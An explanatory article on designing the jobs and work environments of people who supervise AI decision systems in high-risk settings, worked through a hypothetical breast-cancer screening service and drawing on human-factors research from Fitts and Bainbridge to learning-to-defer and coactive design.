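# Designing jobs and work environments for people who supervise AI decision systems in high-risk settings

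## What the job of supervising an AI system consists of

An AI decision system is software that uses machine learning to make, recommend or rank decisions. In high-risk settings, where an error can kill, injure or seriously wrong someone, organisations commonly assign a person to watch the software and correct it. This work is called human oversight, and the person who does it is the system's supervisor (not the person's own manager). Examples include a radiologist who checks a diagnostic program and a caseworker who reviews an algorithm's benefit decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an assigned person monitors the system and intervenes to reduce risk, so noticing an error by luck does not count. They consider oversight effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe.

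Whoever sets up a supervisor's job is designing it, even if they don't think of it that way. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, borrow the term "work design" from organisational psychology. It means the content and organisation of a person's tasks, activities, relationships and responsibilities, so it covers far more than the screen the supervisor uses. Human-factors research, or ergonomics, studies how people perform in work systems and uses the findings to design those systems. One invented case can illustrate most of the design choices.

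### A screening service buys an AI system

A hypothetical hospital service screens 20,000 women a year for breast cancer. Two radiologists independently read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), as is usual in Europe. If either sees something suspicious, a meeting of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Norway's national programme in 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to such a meeting, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). At those rates, the hypothetical service would discuss 1,440 examinations a year, recall 640 women and find 126 cancers, and more than 99% of its examinations would end without a cancer diagnosis.

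The service now brings in software that scores each examination for the likelihood of cancer and flags suspicious areas. Its managers must first decide which images a radiologist will still read. This is task allocation, which means deciding which parts of the work go to the person and which to the machine. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed thirteen studies and found three broad arrangements. The software can replace one of the two readers. It can sort the examinations and determine how many people, if any, look at each image; schemes that automatically cleared the lowest scores removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from human reading. Or it can mark the images and leave the whole decision to the radiologists. These arrangements differ in their degree of automation, which is how much of a task, and how late a stage of it,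 the machine has taken over.

An older edition of the European guidelines recommends reading 60 examinations an hour, while Hovda and colleagues measured a median of 25 seconds per reading in Norway. If the software clears half the examinations and two radiologists still read the rest, the service needs 20,000 readings a year instead of 40,000, or about 333 hours instead of 667 at the guideline pace. But the remaining images are the higher-scoring ones, which probably take longer to read, so that pace may be too fast for them. Workload, the demand that work makes on time and attention, can also be too low, because a reader with very little to do may stop paying attention. In Norway, screen-reading takes up only about 9% of breast radiologists' working time, so whoever supervises the software spends most of the week on other work.

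Authority is the recognised power to reject, change, delay or stop what the system does, and an override is a decision by the supervisor that replaces the system's. Some of the schemes that Sossavi and colleagues describe leave radiologists little room for either. In one, the software recalls the highest-scoring women and the recall cannot be reversed. In another, a woman is recalled if either the software or the single radiologist calls her images abnormal, so the radiologist can add a recall but cannot cancel one. The most common arrangement gives people more authority, because a second specialist settles any disagreement between the software and the first.

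The service must also choose what appears on screen, and when. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, readers saw the software's marks only on examinations with higher scores. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a stricter design, which hid the software's opinion from all the ordinary readers. If they decided against a recall and the software disagreed, a panel of senior readers reviewed the examination with the suspicious regions displayed. The order matters because a reader who sees the mark first may build a judgement around it.

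Finally, the radiologist needs colleagues to share the supervision. In a worked example from hospital radiology, Gaube and colleagues give the front-line radiologist the power to override single outputs, while a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the software's performance. A governance committee can restrict the software to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. One person may fill several of these roles. Researchers call this arrangement a sociotechnical system, meaning that people, technology and organisation form one system whose parts need to be designed together.

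### In the loop, on the loop, and when

Suppose the service has the software clear the lower-scoring half of cases, and those women get a letter with a normal result at six that evening unless a radiologist steps in. Two radiologists read each case in the other half with the software's marks visible, and no result goes out until both have read it.

The radiologists now have two jobs. With the upper half they are "in the loop", because the process cannot produce a result without them. With the lower half they are "on the loop", because the result goes out by default but they can stop or change it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. The difference is what happens if the person does nothing, so a compulsory sign-off is a gate even when the reader clicks "approve" without looking. The usual scales of automation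 hide this difference, since they put a computer that waits for approval only one step below a computer that allows a limited time for a veto.

Baum and Laux reserve the term human oversight for the on-the-loop position. They treat a person who approves every result as part of the process rather than its overseer. This is stricter than ordinary hospital usage, and "supervisor" here covers both positions, partly because the same radiologist will often hold both. Baum and Laux treat that double role as a design problem. Doing the work keeps a person familiar with it but takes away some of the distance that a critic needs. Long exposure to the software can have a similar effect, because a clinician who has learned from it how to recognise danger may apply the same criteria when she corrects it. They propose an independent overseer at another level of the organisation and tools that reveal disagreements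 with outside benchmarks, but concede that neither removes the tension.

Oversight also differs in timing. In real-time (synchronous) oversight, the supervisor can act before a result takes effect, however long ago the system produced it. For example, a radiologist who reviews the day's normal letters at five, an hour before they are sent, is overseeing in real time. After-the-fact (asynchronous) oversight relies on logs and audits. A monthly audit can change how the software treats women next month, but it happens after last month's letters have gone out.

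Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, apply this scheme to a real job reviewing AI output after the fact. For three months they followed eight university tutors who reviewed 159 students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and had to review at least five a week. The lecturer updated the assistant from their feedback only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered.

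The remaining kind is advance (anticipatory) oversight, in which a person sets limits before the system runs. In the screening service, this could mean choosing the score below which the software may clear an image, or requiring a human reader for all women with a previous breast cancer. Baum and Laux count this as oversight, rather than design, only if somebody can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. Advance oversight suits decisions that happen too fast for other kinds of oversight. For example, a driver cannot correct an automatic emergency brake in the moment, but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

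### What a supervisor needs

Putting a person in the right position is not enough to make them an effective supervisor. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions, all of which a supervisor must meet.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory worker whose stop button is broken lacks it. So does a radiologist who can only comment on automatic recalls in a text box that nobody reads, or who has only a split second to veto them.

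Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. A caseworker who sees a risk score, but neither the file nor the reasons behind the score, cannot tell whether it is wrong. Situation awareness, a related term from human factors, refers to knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The screening radiologist has it if she knows that the software has started giving lower scores to images from the new X-ray machine, that some cancers may therefore be in the cleared half, and that the letters go out at six.

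In this scheme, self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, which is due more to the job than to the person.

Supervisors have fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk, but the design of their job can undermine this. For example, a personnel manager may have to invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Paperwork can have a similar effect, since a supervisor who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs stand.

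Two common lapses affect more than one of these conditions. Complacency is checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is following a machine's advice against other available evidence. The radiologist is complacent if she skims the images the software has cleared because it is nearly always right. She shows automation bias if she notices a suspicious shadow but passes the image because the software didn't flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when other manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they normally do in a hospital. Complacency need not be laziness. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other work is rational when the system is reliable.

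Sterz and colleagues reached their four conditions by conceptual argument rather than by testing supervisors, and they deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient". Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and what is enough for overseeing university admissions may be far too little for overseeing a factory robot. Designers therefore cannot use the list to certify a job as safe, but they can use it to identify jobs that cannot work. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions are exactly those for moral responsibility, so a service that withholds power from its supervisors undermines its own grounds for holding them responsible. People seem to feel this link between power and responsibility. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and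 a drone crash than participants who had one.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation of why supervising jobs so often fail these conditions comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they know how to automate. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not automate. In practice, operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

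Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but automation has removed the practice that maintains it. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran processes by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Takeovers are usually needed because something unusual has gone wrong, so they require above-average skill from operators whose skills have declined.

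Watching the system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

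The plant installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether its decisions are correct. He cannot check its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how far his judgement of the results can be trusted. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She considered the resulting job one of the worst kinds, "very boring but very responsible", and mentioned a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

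She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is out of control. Where a person must monitor the computer's decisions, she thought the computer should decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She wrote that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

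Only some of this applies to the screening service. A mammogram doesn't change while a radiologist reads it, so the radiologist never has to take over a process that is already unstable. Bainbridge's concern about knowledge applies better. She worried about plants whose supervisors were former manual operators, because later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Similarly, the service's present radiologists learned on the whole pile, including normal images, but a trainee who arrives next year will see only the upper half. Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. The supervisory task that Bainbridge called impossible is partly possible in screening, because a radiologist who is less accurate than the software overall can still catch some of its errors if the two tend to go wrong on different images.

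Bainbridge's short paper rests on earlier studies and plant experience rather than an experiment of her own, but its argument has held up. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked at case studies from three fields that depend on technology. They found that the technology had become faster and more reliable since 1983, but the ironies remained.

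There are four main views on how to design supervisory work. The oldest is to divide tasks according to what people and machines each do best. Another is to design the person and the machine as one working system, so that each can follow and redirect the other. A broader view considers the whole job, including its variety, its social contacts and the chance to keep learning, and treats contact with the machine as just one part of it. The most sceptical view is that safety should not rest on the individual supervisor at all. The disagreement is about six questions: whether a person can watch a reliable system and catch its rare failures, whether adding a person to a decision improves it, how many systems or cases one person can supervise, who has final authority and what must back it up, whether skill and motivation last in such a job, and what part human-factors researchers should play in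 the design, and when.

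## First view: divide the tasks by what people and machines each do best

People who hold this view say that either the person or the machine does each task better, and that the designer should find out which and assign the task accordingly. They think measurement can mostly settle the question, and that giving a task to whichever does it worse, out of habit or for appearances, makes the system less safe.

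### The 1951 list

The classic statement of this view is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), which Fitts and nine other psychologists prepared for the US board planning the next generation of air-traffic control equipment. It compares people and machines in eleven statements. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general principle) and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

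Some entries were based on measurements. In one experiment, disoriented pilots who could see only their instruments took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft, far slower than an automatic pilot. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do.

The chapter around the list makes a stronger case than the list itself, though it is much less well known. Fitts and his colleagues concluded that having a person monitor an automatic system was one of the worst possible arrangements for keeping that person alert. They proposed that machines monitor people instead. For instance, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace. The railways had long worked this way, with men moving the traffic along and mostly automatic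 machines guarding against collisions. A designer who takes the comparison between people and machines seriously will therefore often avoid creating a supervising job at all, because people are bad at sustained watching.

In 1951 the comparison would have left mammograms entirely to radiologists, because perceiving patterns was on the human side of the list, but today it would not. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a program that, reading images alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. It also cites a review that compared software with radiologists by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without cancer. In reader studies, where radiologists read a prepared set of images, the software scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. But the two performed about equally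 when the software was compared with the decisions radiologists had originally made in real screening.

So whether people or software perform better can differ between a test and a clinic, and from one clinic to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for the software, but predicts a range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. A service that wants to divide tasks by ability therefore has to test the software on its own images first.

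### Levels and stages

A single task can be divided between a person and a machine, although a list of abilities implies that it should go wholly to one or the other. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. The vehicles' tasks varied too much for fixed automation but included stretches that a computer could handle. T. L. Brooks was building a system at the same laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which an operator guided the arm to a nut and recorded the position. The program then gave the nut half a turn, pulled, and turned again if it still met resistance. The operator thus did the perceiving and planning while the computer did the repetitive work, and the operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

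Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possible divisions of labour on a ten-level scale. The table paraphrases the later wording of the scale, which is tidier than the original.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
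| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program determines that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

The scale is mostly about choosing and acting. It has no obvious place for software that circles a suspicious area on a mammogram but recommends nothing, even though that software does much of the radiologist's searching. To address this, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system may automate most of the analysis but leave nearly all the choices to a person.

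In their model, the designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and then checks its likely effects on the person's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If the effects look bad, the designer changes the level and checks again. The designer then tests the levels that pass against further criteria, mainly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Reliability comes late because software can be right nearly all the time and still leave its supervisor unable to deal with the cases it gets wrong.

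The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) design standard sets a similar condition. Its *Automation* chapter permits designers to automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or the person's own performance of the task. Under this rule, designers can't automate a function just because a machine does it better than a person.

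The hypothetical screening service can go through the same steps. Its software fetches each woman's earlier mammograms (gathering), then scores the new images and marks suspicious areas (analysing). Both stages can be highly automated. The choice between recall and a normal result is automated at a low level for the upper half of the pile, where the radiologists decide, and at level 6 for the lower half, where they can only veto the software's choice. The action, sending the letters, is automatic.

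The test of human effects compares the halved reading load with the drawbacks. Radiologists who never open the lower-half images may miss a drift in the software and stop using a veto that almost never seems necessary. Trainees also see too few ordinary images. The managers might respond by having a radiologist read a random tenth of the cleared images before the letters go out. This would add 1,000 readings a year, or about 17 hours at the guideline pace.

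The next considerations are the system's reliability and the harm its errors could do. Suppose that 5% of the service's 126 cancers have scores in the lower half. About six women a year would then receive a false all-clear. The random sample keeps readers informed and in practice, but it is a poor safeguard because, on average, it would include fewer than one of these women. A needless recall is distressing, but further tests can put it right, whereas a missed cancer may go on growing until the next screening round or until the woman notices a symptom. The managers therefore have good reason to clear fewer images automatically, perhaps only the lowest-scoring fifth, while leaving the analysis as automated as before.

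The procedure doesn't determine how much loss of skill is acceptable for a given number of hours saved. Two competent teams could follow it and design different services, although each would have to state what it had given up. Experimenters have since tested one of the procedure's central concerns, that failures become harder to handle as automation reaches later stages.

### Sending each case to the person or the machine

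Computer scientists have turned the same comparison into a calculation that a program runs for every case. They call it learning to defer, meaning to pass a case to a person. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri pioneered the joint training of a predictor and a deferral rule in 2016, and Madras and colleagues added the human expert's decisions to the cost calculation in 2018.

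The rule is to send the case to the person when the machine's expected error cost exceeds the person's expected error cost plus the cost of review. If *m* is the machine's probability of error on this case, *h* the person's, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review, the program sends the case when

*m* × *L* > *h* × *L* + *c*.

Suppose the machine has a 2% chance of error on a case and the person has a 1% chance. An error costs 1,000 and a review costs 5, in whatever units the service uses. Leaving the case with the machine has an expected cost of 20. Sending it to the person has an expected cost of 15, made up of 10 for errors and 5 for the review, so the program sends it. On an easier case, the machine's chance of error might be 0.8% while the person's is still 1%. The expected cost is then 8 with the machine and 15 with the person, so the program leaves the case with the machine.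 The two options cost the same when the machine's chance of error is 1.5%. At 1.2%, the person would still be more accurate, but review would reduce the expected cost of errors by only 2, which is less than the 5 it costs.

The appeal of dividing the work is clearer across 1,000 cases, 100 like the first case and 900 like the second. If the machine decides everything, the expected cost is 9,200. If the person reviews everything, it is 15,000. If the program sends only the 100 harder cases to the person, it is 8,700. Whichever is better overall, this works as long as the person and the machine are each better at some kinds of cases and the program can tell which kinds those are.

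Real screening needs a separate loss value for each kind of error. Suppose (these figures are invented too) that a missed cancer counts as a loss of 20,000, a needless recall as 200 and a review as 5, and that a radiologist misses a quarter of cancers and needlessly recalls 1% of healthy women. If an image that the software would clear has a 0.1% probability of cancer, clearing it has an expected loss of 20. Reviewing it has an expected loss of about 12: 5 for possible misses, 2 for possible needless recalls and 5 for the reader's time. The image therefore goes to the radiologist. At a probability of 0.04%, the expected loss is 8 for clearing and about 9 for review, so the software clears it. The cut-off is near 0.047%, or one cancer in about 2,100 such images. In ordinary practice, somebody picks a cut-off score and leaves the loss values implicit. With this method the service has to state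 them, so anyone who thinks a missed cancer should count for more can work out what would change.

Estimating these probabilities requires past cases that record the machine's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. Developers can train the predictor and the deferral rule together, or train only the rule for an existing predictor. In both cases, the exact loss is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise an easier substitute called a surrogate loss.

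The rule can account for a radiologist who reads some images better than others, but it assumes that the routing itself does not change the radiologist's accuracy. The service's records come from years when radiologists read every image. If the software removes half the images but almost none of the cancers, the cancer rate among the images radiologists read rises from 0.63% to about 1.26%. They also lose the easy images that used to break up a session. These changes might make them more alert or tire them sooner. In the simple example, if the person's error rate rises from 1% to above 1.5%, the first case should no longer go to the person, but the program will keep sending it until somebody updates the estimate.

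*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a routing system for chest X-rays, tested on a simulated radiologist whose accuracy drifted over a working week. The standard version learned one deferral rule for each medical finding and sent her cases at an almost constant rate. The adaptive version let the rule vary with her changing performance, so it sent her more cases when she was accurate and kept more for the machine as she tired. This shows that a program can track a decline in accuracy, but it does not show how real radiologists decline. The drift was also built into the simulation, so the experiment could not show whether the routing had caused any of it.

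Much of the current work has this gap. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical images and hands over single regions, or even single pixels, for an expert to correct. It tests the system with artificial corrections and with outlines that clinicians had drawn beforehand. This is a reasonable way to check whether the system picks the better source for each region. But recorded answers stay the same however many regions the system sends and however tedious they are, so the test relies on the doubtful assumption that an expert's answers would too.

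The cost of review can also change with the experts' workload, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which treats their capacity as limited. If a queue raises the review cost in the first example from 5 to 12, sending the case costs 22 instead of 15, and the machine should keep it even though the person is still twice as accurate. The system in the paper also has to learn from feedback that arrives late and only for some cases, depending on which ones it defers. In a screening service, the equivalent danger is that nobody checks the images the software clears, so mistaken estimates could go unnoticed longest there.

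*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also lets language models in medicine ask for more information before deciding a case or handing it over. This is sensible because a doctor may be no better placed than the model to decide a case when a test result is missing. The study used synthetic cases and had no clinically validated standard for when a handover was appropriate. The paper warns that needless handovers could delay care or add to clinicians' workload, and that the approach would need prospective evaluation before deployment.

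### Moving tasks as conditions change

Adaptive automation applies the comparison continuously. The person does a task under some conditions and the machine does it under others, such as when the person is overloaded or has too little time to react. The engineer William Rouse reasoned that either a person or a computer could do many tasks acceptably, so those tasks need not be assigned permanently to one or the other.

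The designer has to choose what triggers the change. It can be an event. Engineers have tested a system on fighter aircraft that takes control when the aircraft is heading for the ground. The trigger can also be an estimate of workload. Wu and colleagues built a model that delayed messages to car drivers according to the driver's age, the car's speed and the curvature of the road. Or the designer can measure the person directly. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes methods for classifying an operator's functional state in its history of the field. In the screening service, a simple version would lower the number of images per session when reading accuracy starts to fall, or suspend automatic clearing whenever an X-ray machine is replaced.

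Adaptive automation meets the complaint that a fixed allocation suits only average conditions, but each handover brings back the takeover problem that Bainbridge described. Fitts and his colleagues had already written in 1951 that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic shortly before it. The problem matters little for mammograms but a great deal for aircraft, where a machine that takes over when the person is busiest may hand back control when the person is least prepared. Another weakness is that researchers have evaluated many of the detailed allocation models only in laboratories.

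### Jordan's objection

In the best-known attack on this approach, Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines are complementary and that comparing them is a mistake. To compare them, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. But once a task is described that precisely, an engineer can in principle build a machine to do it better, so a designer who carried the comparison through would leave the person out of the system. The comparison also ignores motivation. Unlike a machine, which performs whenever it is switched on, a person capable of a task may be bored or see no point in it. Later critics added that the list is static and leaves out learning, fatigue and changing technology. Some went further and denied that a machine ever simply substitutes for a person.

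Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014. They pointed out that the 1951 report contains much of what critics found missing. Fitts and his colleagues wanted human tasks to be active and intrinsically interesting, and warned that pilots who relied on automatic landing might lose their skill at landing manually. They also considered how many years a controller could stay in the job. De Winter and Dodou replied to Jordan's paradox that the list expressly reserves for people the abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning and judgement.

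The defence against the charge of neglecting motivation holds for the report but not for the list. Many designers have used only the eleven statements, which contain nothing about boredom. The answer to the paradox is also less convincing now, because machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning and perceiving patterns is among the things software does best. Fitts himself had doubts by 1962, when he called his effort to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

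De Winter and Dodou mainly argue that the list does well as a scientific theory of how designers have in fact divided tasks. They consider it simple and applicable to many kinds of system, and they think it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines take over what they do better. In their view, more complete models add detail but lose that generality. They accept that some of the eleven statements may no longer hold.

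This explains why the list has lasted, but a theory of how designers usually divide tasks does not by itself justify dividing them that way. The theory also fits the plants Bainbridge described, where operators got the leftover tasks. The strongest version of the first view is therefore the one in the full 1951 report and the 2000 model, which include the effect on the person in the comparison. It also has a practical advantage over talk of partnership, because an engineer building the screening software needs to know which images it will clear.

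## Second view: design the person and the machine as one working system

The second view holds that automating one task changes all the work around it, so an engineer can know exactly which images the software will clear and still design a bad job. Its supporters first define what the person and the machine have to achieve together, then decide who does what.

### Why allocation is the wrong first question

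When the screening software clears the lower-scoring half of the images, the radiologists' job changes as well as shrinks. Cancer is about twice as common in the images they still read, and someone now has to choose the cut-off score, watch for drift and decide when to hold back the letters. Records from the years when radiologists read everything can't show who is better at these new tasks, because nobody was doing them then.

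Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, use this argument to criticize substitution-based methods, which treat a machine as a replacement part for a person. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the 1951 list.) They argue that a tally of who does what misses the real effects of automation, which are qualitative, because people change their skills and routines to fit the machine. Using a computer's strength to offset a human weakness therefore also creates new strengths and weaknesses that designers often fail to foresee. Dekker and Woods would ask how people and machines can work well together instead of asking who does what.

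*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from aviation, in which ice on the wings gives an aircraft more lift on one side than the other. The automation corrects for this without alerting the crew, who may not learn of the problem until the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late or unprepared. The crew needed a sign that the automation was making unusually large corrections. A more careful comparison of human and machine abilities would not have revealed this need, because the 1951 list would rightly give the job of holding an aircraft level to a machine.

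Erik Hollnagel and David Woods supplied much of the theory in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005). They define a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour based on experience to reach its goals. A person and a machine working together form a joint cognitive system, and so does a whole control room. Hollnagel and Woods study how such a system performs and stays in control when conditions change, and pay less attention to how its parts communicate. A screening service that followed their approach would judge itself by whether it finds cancers in time, including when the software fails, rather than by separate accuracy scores for software and radiologists.

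The theory is much more useful for describing work than for deciding what to build. Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, are sympathetic to it but find no clear path from its field observations to a design.

### What makes a machine a team player

Klein and colleagues based their requirements on how people work together. The participants in a joint activity agree, often tacitly, to pursue it together and to give notice if they drop out, which the paper calls a Basic Compact. They can predict and redirect one another. They also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

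The paper derives ten challenges for designers from this. A machine should keep to the compact, model its partners' intentions, behave predictably and accept direction. It should make its status and what it will do next obvious, and interpret its partners' signals. It should also be able to negotiate goals, work with plans that people revise as they go, help direct attention to what matters, and limit the effort that coordination takes.

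The effort of coordinating is easy to underestimate. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called the man to check, which was an aide's work.

Some of the ten also conflict. For example, a machine that adapts to its partner becomes harder to predict. Suppose the screening software learned which marks a radiologist usually ignores and stopped showing them to her. She could no longer tell whether the software had found nothing in an unmarked image or had hidden a mark she would usually ignore. Alarms have a related problem, because a fixed threshold usually triggers them too early, which makes them a nuisance, or too late to help.

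Klein and colleagues conceded in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They thought machines might one day be team members like a young child or a novice, literal-minded and poor at anticipating. Language models can now discuss a goal in ordinary words, which removes part of this objection but doesn't make them easier to predict.

### Coactive design

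In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two properties that designers must build in from the beginning. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it fluently. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) treat predictability as a third property and base a design method on all three.

The designer first breaks the work into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each one requires. Next, the designer picks a possible performer for each subtask and rates how well that performer could do it alone: fully, with less than perfect reliability, only partly, or not at all. The designer then rates the support that each of the other team members could give as indispensable, as improving reliability or efficiency, or as none. The designer repeats the exercise with a different performer.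 Indispensable support creates what Johnson and colleagues call a hard dependency, and helpful but optional support creates a soft one. In their experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

Finally, the designer chooses which of these relationships to support and works out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong built in 2001. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable, and a person could help with that. To do so, the person had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask reliably before driving on, and the answer had to change what the robot did. Fong met all three requirements with a picture and a yes-or-no question on a handheld computer.

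The same steps work for the hypothetical screening service. The ratings in this table are invented, and the software is the performer throughout.

| Subtask | What the software can do alone | What staff can add | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find suspicious areas | All of it, but not with full reliability | A radiologist makes it more reliable | She sees the marks and can add or reject one |
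| Allow for a lump that the woman has reported | Nothing, because it processes only images | The radiographer who takes the X-ray is indispensable | A recorded lump sends the examination to a radiologist, whatever its score |
| Notice that a new X-ray machine has shifted the scores | Part of it: it can count scores but not find the cause | A radiologist or physicist is indispensable | Staff see the share of images cleared for each machine and can suspend clearing for one of them |
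| Clear normal images | All of it, but not with full reliability | A radiologist makes it more reliable | She knows by four o'clock which letters will go out at six, and can hold any of them |

The second row shows a gap in the service's plan. A woman mentions a lump to the radiographer, her images score low, and at six she gets a letter with a normal result. The service had the information about the lump, but no radiologist saw it. To fix this, the radiographer needs a way to direct the software, such as a box to tick. The radiologist needs to see the note about the lump beside the images, and both need to be able to rely on the software never to clear an examination that has such a note. A comparison of how well radiologists and software read images would not have led to these requirements, because it would leave out what the woman told the radiographer.

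Each remedy can create new dependencies, so the method ends by checking the whole design again. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a guide dog, which helps a blind person find the way but needs its owner to tell it where to go. If radiographers ticked the box for 3% of the 10,000 women whose images the software would have cleared, 300 examinations would return to the radiologists. With two readers each, these would add ten hours of reading a year at the guideline pace. The service would also have to tell radiographers which complaints count.

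Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a delayed connection, and had to make it walk over rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a tap. The group first tried to automate part of the hose task by recording a successful grasp and playing it back. This kept failing because the robot could not check its grasp and the operator had no chance to. Playing the recording one step at a time let the operator see a failure coming, but the operator could then only abort and record a new script. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs of the contest, the team used 50 scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time.

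The team came first of 26, with 52 of a possible 60 points against 39 for the runner-up. This is good evidence that a highly interactive design can work. It is weaker evidence for the method, because Johnson and colleagues were reporting on their own team and its lead may have come from better programming. The scripting story is better evidence, since the same people tried three designs on the same task. But their operator could give one robot undivided attention for half an hour, and no radiologist can give that kind of attention to 10,000 cleared examinations.

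### When the organisation of the work keeps changing

An interdependence table needs a list of subtasks and a list of people. In emergencies both can change within minutes, and Naikar and colleagues think designers should prepare for that with cognitive work analysis, a framework that Jens Rasmussen and others developed in the 1990s. It goes through five questions:

1. What is the system for, and what do its resources and surroundings permit?
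2. What needs doing in the situations that recur?
3. In what different ways could it be done?
4. Who could do it?
5. What abilities would they need?

The first three leave open whether a person or a machine does the work. The fourth rules out only the people or machines that could not do it, so several candidates usually remain, and the designer tries to equip all of them. Naikar and colleagues prefer this to recording how people work now, because such a record reflects current tools and covers only the events that occurred during the observation.

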